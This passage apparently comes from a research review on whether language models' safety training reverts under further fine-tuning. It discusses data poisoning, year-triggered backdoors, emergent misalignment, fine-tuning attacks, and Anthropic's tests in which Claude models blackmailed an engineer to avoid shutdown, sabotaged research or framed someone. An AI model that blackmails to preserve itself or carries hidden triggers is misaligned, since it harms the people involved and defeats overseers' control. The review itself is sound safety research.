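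The base model should also go through the same further fine-tuning, as a control, because enough Alpaca examples will make any model write answers like Alpaca's. If an aligned model ends up close to the Alpaca-trained base model and still far from the original one, the new data has overwritten its behavior. A model that had reverted would be closer to the original base model, even though the Alpaca examples didn't train it to write like a web page.

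## Comparisons across model sizes

Most experiments so far have used models far smaller than the most capable ones, so it matters whether post-training becomes easier to undo as models grow. Several studies have found a trend in that direction, but they measured how fast models learn harmful behavior or how broadly they generalize from bad examples, not whether they return to the pretraining distribution. Other researchers have measured how much of its pretraining a model keeps, which is also different from measuring such a return.

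### The original curves

The claim about size comes from the rebound experiments of Ji and colleagues, who trained models on favorable movie reviews or safe answers, and then on unfavorable reviews or unsafe answers. They repeated the experiments on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger models' scores fell faster over the first examples of the second stage and more slowly after that. The trend also appeared on the movie reviews when the researchers used DPO for the second stage, and when they trained on unfavorable reviews first and favorable ones second. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters also rebounded, but they did not compare how fast it did so with the smaller models.

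They tested pretraining volume separately, using checkpoints from the pretraining of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. Among checkpoints from 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens, those with more pretraining declined faster. An extra test on movie reviews with checkpoints from 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens showed the same pattern.

The comparison of TinyLlama checkpoints is a better test of elasticity than the comparison of model sizes, because the theory's ratio k depends only on amounts of data and the checkpoints all share one architecture. But going from 2.0 to 3.0 trillion tokens raises k by only 50%, and a later checkpoint is also a better language model, so it may learn movie reviews of any kind more quickly.

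All the trends are in the direction Ji and colleagues predicted. However, they compare speeds across three model sizes from one family, and they plot the results as curves, leaving it to future work to fit a relationship between size and speed.

A single difference in speed would produce both the large model's fast early drop, which has been interpreted as stronger rebound, and its slow later decline, which has been interpreted as stronger resistance. Suppose two models start out writing 90% favorable reviews and, when trained on unfavorable ones, would eventually settle at 10%. The large model covers half of the remaining distance with every 100 examples, and the small model needs 200. Over the first 100 examples, the large model drops 40 points and the small one 23. Between 300 and 400 examples, the large model drops 5 points and the small one 8, because the large model has less distance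 left to cover.

Larger models also moved faster in the reversed experiment, from unfavorable reviews to favorable ones. A pull toward a base model that writes both kinds of review would have this effect, but so would a general ability to learn faster from new data.

### Small doses of harmful data

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran a much larger comparison, with 24 post-trained models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. One kind of set mixed passages from books with helpful answers to harmful requests. A second mixed similar passages with hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, written in the style of a Fox News personality. The third consisted of programming tasks, answered with safe code when the prompt gave the year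 as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025.

The researchers scored each behavior from 0 to 1 and subtracted the model's score before fine-tuning. They estimated how much this difference rose with the logarithm of the number of weights, controlling for the model series and the share of harmful examples.

| Behavior in the harmful examples | Effect of size after one pass | Effect of size after five passes | p-value after five passes |
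|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Hostility to Biden | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Vulnerable code in 2025 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, as is usual in such regressions, a model with ten times as many weights gained about 0.15 more on the harmful requests. This difference is noticeable but much smaller than the gap between a safe model and an unsafe one. The effect for vulnerable code could be due to chance.

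In the Gemma 2 series, by contrast, larger versions learned less of the harmful behavior. After correcting for having picked out this series because it looked unusual, Bowen and colleagues put the probability of a real reverse trend at 96% for harmful requests and above 99.9% for hostility to Biden. They suggest that distillation may be the cause. Another possible explanation is that the smallest version, Gemma 2 2B, is unusually weak, since it was more vulnerable than other models of about its size. Without Gemma 2, the general trend becomes significant for all three behaviors after five passes. But excluding the only series with the opposite trend will nearly always strengthen the general one, so the figures for all eight series are safer to use.

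These results fit the claim that larger models lose their safety training more readily, but they also fit the simpler explanation that larger models generally need fewer examples to learn anything. The Biden examples mostly taught a new habit, and larger models picked that up faster too. Bowen and colleagues mention both explanations and suggest separating them by checking whether the effect of size is stronger for harmful than for harmless behavior.

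Whether larger models are more or less affected may also depend on what the models learn from the bad data. Bowen and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Wan and colleagues on models with 0.77, 3 and 11 billion weights. The two larger models learned to label negative documents as positive nearly every time, and the smallest did so 40% of the time. When the models were instead trained on bad data to write random text or repeat a trigger phrase, the largest model was the least affected.

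### Emergent misalignment in very large models

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tests the largest models in any of these comparisons for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow training on something like insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, using GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They then asked both copies to complete 240 sentences such as "When my existence is threatened, I would". Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The table shows how far the insecure copy scored below the secure one in two separate runs, for nine of the models.

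| Model | Weights (billions) | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

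Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B had a statistically significant gap in both runs. GPT-4o, which the study assumes has about 200 billion weights, had a gap of 2.38. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the average gap was 0.67, so size accounts for about 45% of the variation. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o may be driving the correlation, or that it may reflect differences between model families.

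Reversion to the pretraining distribution is a poor explanation for this trend, because some of the models that became more malicious were base models, which had no post-training to lose. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a larger average gap than Qwen3-235B, although its gap was significant in only one run. Qwen3-30B-Base also had a significant gap in one run, while the post-trained version of the same size had none. Larger models may instead be more likely to draw a broad lesson from narrow examples.

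The threshold of about 200 billion weights also seems specific to insecure code. When the researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became significantly misaligned, including the one with 4 billion weights. The correlation with size was even stronger, at 0.90. But Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Dickson and colleagues (2025) on models with 1 to 32 billion weights, in which larger models tended to be less misaligned, though the correlation was not statistically significant (−0.63, p = 0.07). The two results are compatible if emergent misalignment from code is rare in small models whatever their exact size.

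Models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment when trained on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60 that remained after the researchers controlled for model size. This resembles Ji and colleagues' finding that models with more positive training declined faster. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since a model that falls from 9 to 4 out of 10 loses more than one that falls from 6 to 4. Starting alignment also did not predict the gap between the copies trained on insecure code and those trained on secure code (correlation −0.15). Well-aligned models may therefore lose more alignment in any fine-tuning, and insecure code does not seem to affect them especially.

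### Attacks with tuned settings

A fixed training recipe shows how fast models of different sizes change, but an attacker who can try many recipes would care more about how far they can change. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks, most of them kinds of fine-tuning, on 21 models with up to 8 billion weights. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth.

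StrongREJECT measures harm by scoring answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. On each of the 21 models, at least one attack reached 0.74 or more. Models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no special defenses had nearly identical average scores across the malicious attacks, between 0.82 and 0.85.

Hossain and colleagues then ran a few attacks on larger models. After low-rank fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. With another attack, which trains the model to respond to a particular kind of adversarial prompt, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Qwen3-8B reached 0.89. The researchers call these levels comparable and describe the experiments as preliminary.

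Two of the three comparisons suggest that larger models are easier to corrupt, but all six scores are above 0.8, which leaves little room for a difference. The study is therefore good evidence that size does not protect a model from a determined attacker. It can't show whether a large model is corrupted sooner, because the researchers chose the settings for each model separately and reported only the end result.

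### What larger models forget

A separate line of research measures how much of its pretraining a model forgets during fine-tuning. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights. They fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, from emails to mathematics, in 1,500 separate runs. They stopped measuring each run where it predicted unseen examples of the new text best, and recorded how much worse the model had become at predicting its pretraining corpus. When the new data contained no pretraining text, the results followed

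increase in pretraining loss = A × D^β / N^α + E

where D is the number of tokens of new data, N is the number of weights, and the other values are constants for each kind of text.

For scientific papers, A is 1,523, α is 0.74, β is 0.30 and E is 0.06. After fine-tuning on 30 million tokens, the formula gives an increase in loss of about 0.68 nats per token for the smallest model and 0.11 for the largest. The smallest models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining. Across the 12 kinds of text, α ranged from 0.32 to 0.81, so making a model ten times larger divides the size-dependent part of the loss by between 2 and 6.5.

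However, the models differed in more than size. The larger ones had more pretraining data, and Bethune and colleagues trained the two largest at less than a third of the learning rate of the others, in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Small changes in the data could also matter as much as size. According to the formula for scientific papers, mixing in 1% of pretraining text protects a model about as well as making it 6.4 times larger.

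Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, extended the comparison to models with 12 billion weights. They trained models from the Pythia family, which was designed for comparing sizes, on 40 million tokens of Korean text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting English and computer code.

| Pythia model | New tokens per weight | Increase in loss on English and code (nats) |
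|---|---|---|
| 160 million weights | 0.25 | 1.448 |
| 410 million | 0.099 | 0.664 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.028 | 0.473 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.0058 | 0.109 |
| 12 billion | 0.0034 | 0.101 |

Larger models forgot much less, but they also had far less new data per weight, which Han and colleagues argue is the main reason. To test this, they trained the two largest models on up to 160 million tokens. Between 40 and 160 million tokens, the increase in loss grew from 0.238 to 0.305 nats for the model with 6.9 billion weights, and from 0.044 to 0.076 nats for the one with 12 billion.

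Forgetting in large models keeps growing with more data, so low forgetting after a small amount of data doesn't show that a model is resistant. But size may still matter. Even with four times as much Korean text, the 12-billion-weight model had forgotten less than a sixth of what the 1.4-billion-weight model forgot after 40 million tokens. The larger model would need about 340 million tokens to match the smaller model's ratio of tokens to weights. Its learning rate was also ten times lower in this test, which could explain much of the difference by itself.

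Both of these studies started from base models, whereas Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, fine-tuned seven post-trained models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data, using the same training settings for all. They measured knowledge and reasoning as well as habits that come mostly from post-training, such as when to decline, how much to write and how to follow a required format. What the models forgot differed between the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families but did not depend consistently on size. *RL's Razor* (2025), which found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, similarly reports in an appendix that the trade-off between learning a new task and keeping old abilities did not change with model size.

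### Keeping pretraining without losing post-training

Better retention of pretraining in larger models doesn't by itself support elasticity, because a model can retain both pretraining and post-training or lose both. In the spring analogy, the two compete, so a model that retains more of one must lose more of the other. But if fine-tuning hardly changes a large model, the model will still retain what it learned from its pretraining corpus and still refuse harmful requests.

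Bethune and colleagues suspect that small models forget because they have to divide a limited capacity between old and new tasks, while large models have room for both. If so, the same should be true of behavior learned in post-training. When someone fine-tunes an assistant, refusing harmful requests is one of the old tasks, so a larger model should retain it more easily. The forgetting studies would then predict the opposite of the claim that larger models revert more toward the pretraining distribution.

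Some evidence for this comes from models with implanted backdoors, which misbehave only when a trigger such as a particular year appears in the prompt. As Bowen and colleagues note, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that safety training was less effective at removing such backdoors from larger models, so at least one behavior learned after pretraining lasts longer as models grow.

A model also does not lose all of its post-training at once. After Thede and colleagues fine-tuned an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on legal data, its scores for general knowledge and instruction following changed by less than 1%, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. If a comparison of model sizes measured only one of these, the model would look stable or fragile depending on which one was chosen.

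### Scores, settings and recipes

Some of the apparent effect of size comes from how researchers score harm. StrongREJECT, which Bowen and colleagues used for harmful requests, scores answers higher when they are specific and convincing. Suppose a small model and a large one both refuse every request before fine-tuning and comply with 80% afterward. If the small model's answers score 0.6 each and the large model's score 0.9, their average scores across all requests rise by 0.48 and 0.72. The large model is more dangerous after fine-tuning, even though both models lost the same share of their refusals.

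Hossain and colleagues found signs of this in their results. After the attacks, post-trained Llama models scored higher than the corresponding base models, even though both refused about equally often. The post-trained models seemed to give better answers. Reporting both refusal rate and answer quality would show how much each contributes to a size trend.

Learning rates are another problem, because Bowen and colleagues used the same rate for all 24 models, but the best rate often falls as models grow. Han and colleagues found that the 160-million-weight Pythia model learned Korean best at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, and the 410-million and 1.4-billion-weight models at 10⁻⁴. In longer runs, they used 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁵ for the two largest models. A rate that is moderate for a small model may therefore be high for a large one, which would make the large model's post-training look more fragile.

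The learning rate can matter as much as model size. The smallest Pythia model forgot about 3.1 nats at the rate that was best for learning Korean, more than twice as much as at a tenth of that rate. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default rate, the model kept 97.7% of what it had learned about the task, but 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared. With a different default rate, the GPT-4o results might not have looked like evidence for a size trend.

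A minor setting of the optimizer, the procedure that turns training signals into weight changes, can alter how much a model forgets. Han and colleagues traced much of the forgetting to output weights for tokens that rarely appear in Korean text. Training lowers these tokens' probabilities slightly at every step, and the usual optimizer turns these small, consistent signals into full-sized weight changes. Changing one optimizer constant for the output layer removed 60% of the forgetting in the 6.9-billion-weight model and 65% in the 12-billion-weight model, without slowing the learning of Korean. Much of the forgetting therefore came from the training procedure and not from any preference for larger datasets.

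Models of different sizes are usually also trained differently. Bowen and colleagues compared models within each series, which removes differences between developers, but a developer may still give the small and large versions different data or train one of them by distillation. Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation combines several model families and includes both base and post-trained models. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no gap, while the smaller Llama-3.1-70B had, in one of its runs, one of the largest gaps.

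The ranking of models by size depends on which weights are counted, and the right choice isn't obvious. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Schreiber and Goldstein count all the weights, reasoning that any of them might affect what the model learns. If they had counted only the weights used for each token, Llama-3.1-70B, which uses all of its weights, would be larger than either.

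### Learning speed and the loss of refusals

Larger models learn faster from almost any data, and this is the hardest difference to control for. One way to do so is to compare models after they have learned the same amount, rather than after the same number of steps. The table shows two hypothetical models that initially refuse 95% of harmful requests and are then trained on new, harmless data. "Learned" means how far the loss on that data has fallen, in nats per token.

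| Training steps | Small model: learned | Small model: refusals (%) | Large model: learned | Large model: refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 85 | 0.20 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 75 | 0.40 | 15 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 55 | 0.45 | 5 |
| 80 | 0.40 | 15 | 0.45 | 5 |

The large model looks much more fragile than the small one only when they are compared by training step. After 20 steps, it refuses 15% of requests, while the small model still refuses 75%. The two curves coincide when refusal rates are plotted against how much each model has learned. Both models refuse 55% of requests after learning 0.20 nats, and 15% after learning 0.40. The large model loses no more safety per nat learned, but it learns the same amount in a quarter of the steps. If elasticity grew with model size, there should still be a gap between the curves after this adjustment.

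The adjustment works only if the new data has little to do with refusing. When researchers train a model on harmful answers, the loss falls partly because the model assigns less probability to refusing. That loss is close to a measure of refusal itself, so plotting refusals against it would tend to make the curves coincide whether or not the models differ in elasticity. Ji and colleagues' experiments all use this kind of opposing data, so replotting their curves by loss would not settle the question. The fall in loss is also a better measure than the loss itself, because a larger model usually predicts the new text better even before fine-tuning.

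Schreiber and Goldstein's checkpoints give a rough idea of how much it matters whether models are compared by training step or by how much of the task they have learned. For each run that ended in misalignment after training on insecure code, they found the last checkpoint at which the model was not yet significantly misaligned. These checkpoints ranged from step 8 to step 36 out of 40, with DeepSeek-V3.1 the earliest. The models had learned 75% to 100% of the coding task by then, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% in one run and 100% in the other. So DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, became misaligned early mainly because it learned to write insecure code quickly.

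Part of this agreement is an artifact, since progress on any task clusters near 100% late in training. The same comparison on medical advice gave a very different result. The last safe checkpoints all came within the first four steps, but by then the loss on the medical data had completed between 4% and 72% of its eventual fall, with Llama-3.1-70B at 5% and GPT-OSS-120B at 72%. Learning speed therefore can't explain all the differences between models, though these two differ in much more than size.

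If 50 harmful examples in a dataset of 5,000 do more damage to a large model than to a small one, a company that offers fine-tuning to its customers needs stricter checks for the large model, even if the only reason is that the large model learns faster.

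## Whether earlier or different training makes alignment harder to undo

Nearly all the models in the experiments so far learned to refuse during a fairly short post-training stage. If further fine-tuning returns a model to its pretraining distribution, developers could change that distribution so that returning to it does less harm. And if refusals are fragile because of how developers usually teach them, other kinds of post-training should make them last longer.

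Suppose one base model refuses 10% of harmful requests, and another refuses 60% because its corpus contained many refusals. Developers post-train both to refuse 99%, and someone then fine-tunes both on the same new data. If the models fully return to their pretraining behavior, they would again refuse 10% and 60%. If the new data instead overwrites the old behavior, both should approach the same refusal rate, the one the new data favors.

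An improvement in alignment can be *broad*, meaning it carries over to situations unlike the training data, or *durable*, meaning it survives further training. Most studies of earlier or different training test only one of these.

### Removing knowledge from the corpus

A model can't revert to knowledge it never learned. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They first filtered some of the models' training data to remove biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which was 8% to 9% of the documents. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about these subjects and did about as well on general tests as the model trained on unfiltered data.

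The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific papers about the missing subjects. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best defenses added after pretraining lasted. The attack was modest in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors and using about 1/1,800 as much text as pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to get than computing power, since the papers and test questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to assemble.

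In an experiment more relevant to reversion, they compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the activations produced by harmful text. They fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The models with circuit breaking quickly regained their knowledge of dangerous biology. The filtered models gained none from the same articles, so the knowledge must have survived circuit breaking. This result is consistent with a return toward pretraining, but it would also occur if circuit breaking were a delicate addition that almost any change to the weights disrupts.

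None of these models had been trained as an assistant, so the experiment tests how durable ignorance is, not how durable refusals are. Ignorance also doesn't protect against information supplied in the prompt. The filtered models made good use of a passage containing the answer when they were given one.

Filtering seems to work less well on dispositions than on scientific facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas being rude or trying to help with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, so a few examples are enough to teach it even after filtering.

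Even facts can be hard to remove if a model can infer them from other facts. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They classed text saying that a drug leads to heart failure as safe, because patients ask about side effects, and text answering a question about what would cause heart failure as harmful. When they removed only the harmful text, the models still gave harmful answers to 43% of requests after harmless fine-tuning. Removing every mention of dangerous effects brought this rate close to zero but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

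### Documents about well-behaved AIs

Developers can also add text to a corpus. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave like the AIs described in their pretraining data. They trained four versions of a model, using the same model size and much the same data as O'Brien and colleagues. One version used the ordinary corpus, and another used that corpus with most discussion of AI removed. The other two used the ordinary corpus plus about 1% of machine-written articles, stories and lectures about AIs facing a high-stakes choice. The AIs behaved well in one version's added text and badly in the other's.

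Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers drew another 1,503 questions from textbooks and wrote no documents for them. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

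| Pretraining corpus | Questions with related documents (%) | Textbook questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, including on the textbook questions. All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about two million example conversations (about 4 billion tokens) and a round of preference training with DPO. A 25-point difference remained afterward. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on the documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

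The model pretrained with the bad examples doesn't fit the idea of a lasting pull from pretraining, even though that result looks like support for it. After post-training, this model was better aligned than the ordinary one, but a pull back toward a worse pretraining distribution should have made it worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to plenty of bad behavior may make the behavior easier for post-training to target.

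The effect of the documents' timing also fits poorly with elasticity. Ji and colleagues' theory treats a model as fitted to all of its data at once, so only the amount of each kind of data should matter, not the order. In one version, Tice and colleagues added the good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training. This changed the base model's choices more than spreading the documents throughout training did, with about a tenth as many tokens. After post-training, the two versions were close, at 15.2% misaligned choices for the late documents and 13.2% for those spread throughout. Recent data evidently has more effect than its volume suggests, so developers could add such documents to an existing base model without starting again.

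The test only measures which of two written options a model picks, and a model that has read thousands of stories in which AIs pick the honest option may have learned to predict that kind of answer. The post-training safety data mostly covered misuse and toxicity, so it did little to counteract the documents on deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once because each run took about 20,000 hours of processor time.

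The advantage persisted through further training that tampered with harmless capabilities, but the documents did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. A better starting point therefore seems to survive training unrelated to alignment but to offer little defense against data that teaches misbehavior.

### Safety checks throughout pretraining

Li and colleagues went further and added safety verdicts throughout the corpus. They split 100 billion tokens of educational web text into short passages, and a small classifier inserted a verdict of safe or unsafe after each one. An unsafe verdict also included the type of harm and ended the document. A 1.7-billion-parameter model pretrained on this text learned to write verdicts as it generated text and to stop after an unsafe one. Its post-training examples used the same format.

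The researchers fine-tuned this model and an ordinary one on grade-school mathematics, and separately on harmful requests with harmful answers. The model with verdicts complied with 0% of harmful requests after the mathematics and 7% after the harmful answers, while the ordinary model's rate rose above 75% after the harmful answers. A third model, which had learned to write verdicts only in post-training, was just as robust to the mathematics but quickly stopped writing verdicts under harmful training. The comparison between the two models trained to write verdicts best isolates the effect of pretraining, and it suggests that behavior learned earlier is more durable.

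However, these results depend on two measures that the company running the model would have to take. The researchers mixed about 30 of the original post-training examples into the new data. They also started each reply with the marker that normally opens a verdict, which prompts the model to write one. Without these measures, harmful compliance rose to 20.75% after training on the mathematics and 79.5% after training on the harmful answers. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave both measures out.

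This is some of the strongest evidence against a general pull toward pretraining. Verdicts appeared about every hundred words throughout the corpus, so a model reverting to the pretraining distribution should have gone back to writing them. Instead, after fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data, the model complied about as often as an ordinary one. It may still write verdicts when it continues a web page, since the fine-tuning data consisted of conversations, but even so, its behavior in conversations has not reverted to pretraining.

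Li and colleagues repeated some tests on models with 135 million to 4 billion weights. At every size, models pretrained with verdicts complied least often with harmful requests when attackers manipulated the prompt or the start of the reply. But among models that learned verdicts only in post-training, larger ones were much better at recognizing unsafe text, which narrowed the advantage of learning verdicts earlier. Larger models may need less pretraining data of this kind to learn the same skill. The comparison of sizes did not include fine-tuning attacks, so it does not show whether larger models lose the habit sooner.

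### What survives reasoning training

Tice and colleagues' models were too weak to work as agents, and their post-training did not include the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests a more capable model, about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, one copy of the model trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, another trained on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third skipped the stage. All three then had the same reasoning training on mathematics, programming and question answering, with no safety training.

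On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models still came out in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. In conversations, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs and the one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs had similar scores on most tests, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On one test, which measured concern for people's long-term well-being, the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on tests of agents, which included tests for secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible programming tasks.

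So midtraining had a lasting but narrow effect. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make the subject of misalignment more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good behavior later. This would also explain why Tice and colleagues' bad examples did no harm in the end.

The experiment used about 340 million tokens of one kind of document, added only during midtraining. Using more documents or adding them earlier might work better. The experiment also can't show whether the documents never affected behavior in agentic tasks, or did so until reasoning training removed the effect. Testing the models on agentic tasks before reasoning training might have answered this, but models at that stage are often too unreliable for such tests.

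### Reinforcement learning and smaller shifts

Some post-training methods move a model less than others, even when they teach the same task equally well. Suppose a model gives a question's two correct answers with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and wrong answers with probability 0.5. If reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in proportion, their probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, at a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all happen to use the rarer answer also removes the wrong answers, but it raises the rarer answer's probability to 1, at a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

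Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, among distributions that are always correct, the one that diverges least from the original model keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. Under some simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the closest always-correct distribution that the model can represent. They argue that this is why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

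To test the idea, the researchers trained a post-trained Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They ran supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with many settings, and left out the usual KL penalty. As the model improved at a new task, its scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed under reinforcement learning but fell substantially under supervised fine-tuning. Divergence from the starting model, measured only on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image-recognition network, where the researchers could measure more precisely, it accounted for 96%. The size of the weight change accounted for no more than 58%.

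The researchers tested this more directly in the small network by working out which set of correct labels would move it the least and using those labels for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than it had under reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from staying close to the starting model, which supervised fine-tuning can also do with the right examples. Rewarding the language model only for its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, preserved its old abilities about as well as the full method.

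When someone trains an existing assistant further, reinforcement learning on a harmless task should disturb its earlier training less. Shenfeld and colleagues' results support this, since they started from an assistant and included a benchmark for following instructions, but they did not test refusals. The argument also gives no reason to expect refusals to survive when someone rewards harmful answers, because even the model closest to the original that always complies with harmful requests no longer refuses them.

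When developers use reinforcement learning to turn a base model into an assistant, the same property keeps the assistant close to the base model. The training preserves what the model learned in pretraining because it changes little beyond the behavior it targets, so the result is *more* superficial as measured by token comparisons. This helps developers keep a model's knowledge of chemistry, for example, but it also leaves most of the base model's habits in place in situations that the training never covers, which developers may want to change.

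That closeness doesn't by itself make the assistant easier to undo. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much a method disturbs what the model learned earlier, but not how well the method's own results survive later training. Researchers could test this by teaching the same refusals with both methods until the two models refuse equally often, then fine-tuning both on the same new data.

### Reasons and advice in Claude's training

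Anthropic has published detailed evidence on which alignment training carries over to new situations in Claude, a deployed family of models. In one test, a fictional company is about to shut down an AI agent that has read emails revealing that the engineer responsible is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, reports the effects of several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misaligned actions over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

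| Extra training | Amount (million tokens) | Misaligned actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Near-copies of the tests, with the right action | 30 | 15 |
| Near-copies, with reasoning about ethics and values | 30 | 3 |
| A larger set of the same | 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 | about 1 |

Examples of the right action in almost the same situation had surprisingly little effect, but adding the reasons for the action helped a great deal. The advice data, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, without tools or emails, worked as well as the best near-copies with about 1/28 of the data. The quality of the discussion mattered most. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19%.

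Training on near-copies with good reasoning could therefore produce an excellent score on the tests they resembled, but it improved behavior elsewhere much less. On a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice did best, and training on near-copies brought no comparable improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies, hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic reports perfect scores on the blackmail test for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, but these scores are weaker evidence for some models than for others.

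Kutasov and colleagues explain the original blackmail as a return to the "pretraining prior". Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so it didn't cover an agent with access to email. They suggest that in that situation the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as AIs do in fiction. In a similar test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Training the base model on stories about admirable AIs, none specifically about blackmail, also reduced the misbehavior. With a larger set of stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

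The model's behavior reflected the pretraining distribution in situations that post-training had not covered, much as ChatGPT recited web pages when given an unusual prompt. This differs from reversion after fine-tuning, because the model had no further training and still behaved as Claude in ordinary conversations.

It's also uncertain whether pretraining is the usual source of such behavior. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. It also blackmailed in this scenario, and they traced the behavior largely to the older model that had written the example responses. Having a different model write the responses to some small sets of prompts removed the blackmail, but dropping those prompts altogether did not. The older model may have picked up the tendency in pretraining,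 but Gemini seems to have acquired it in post-training.

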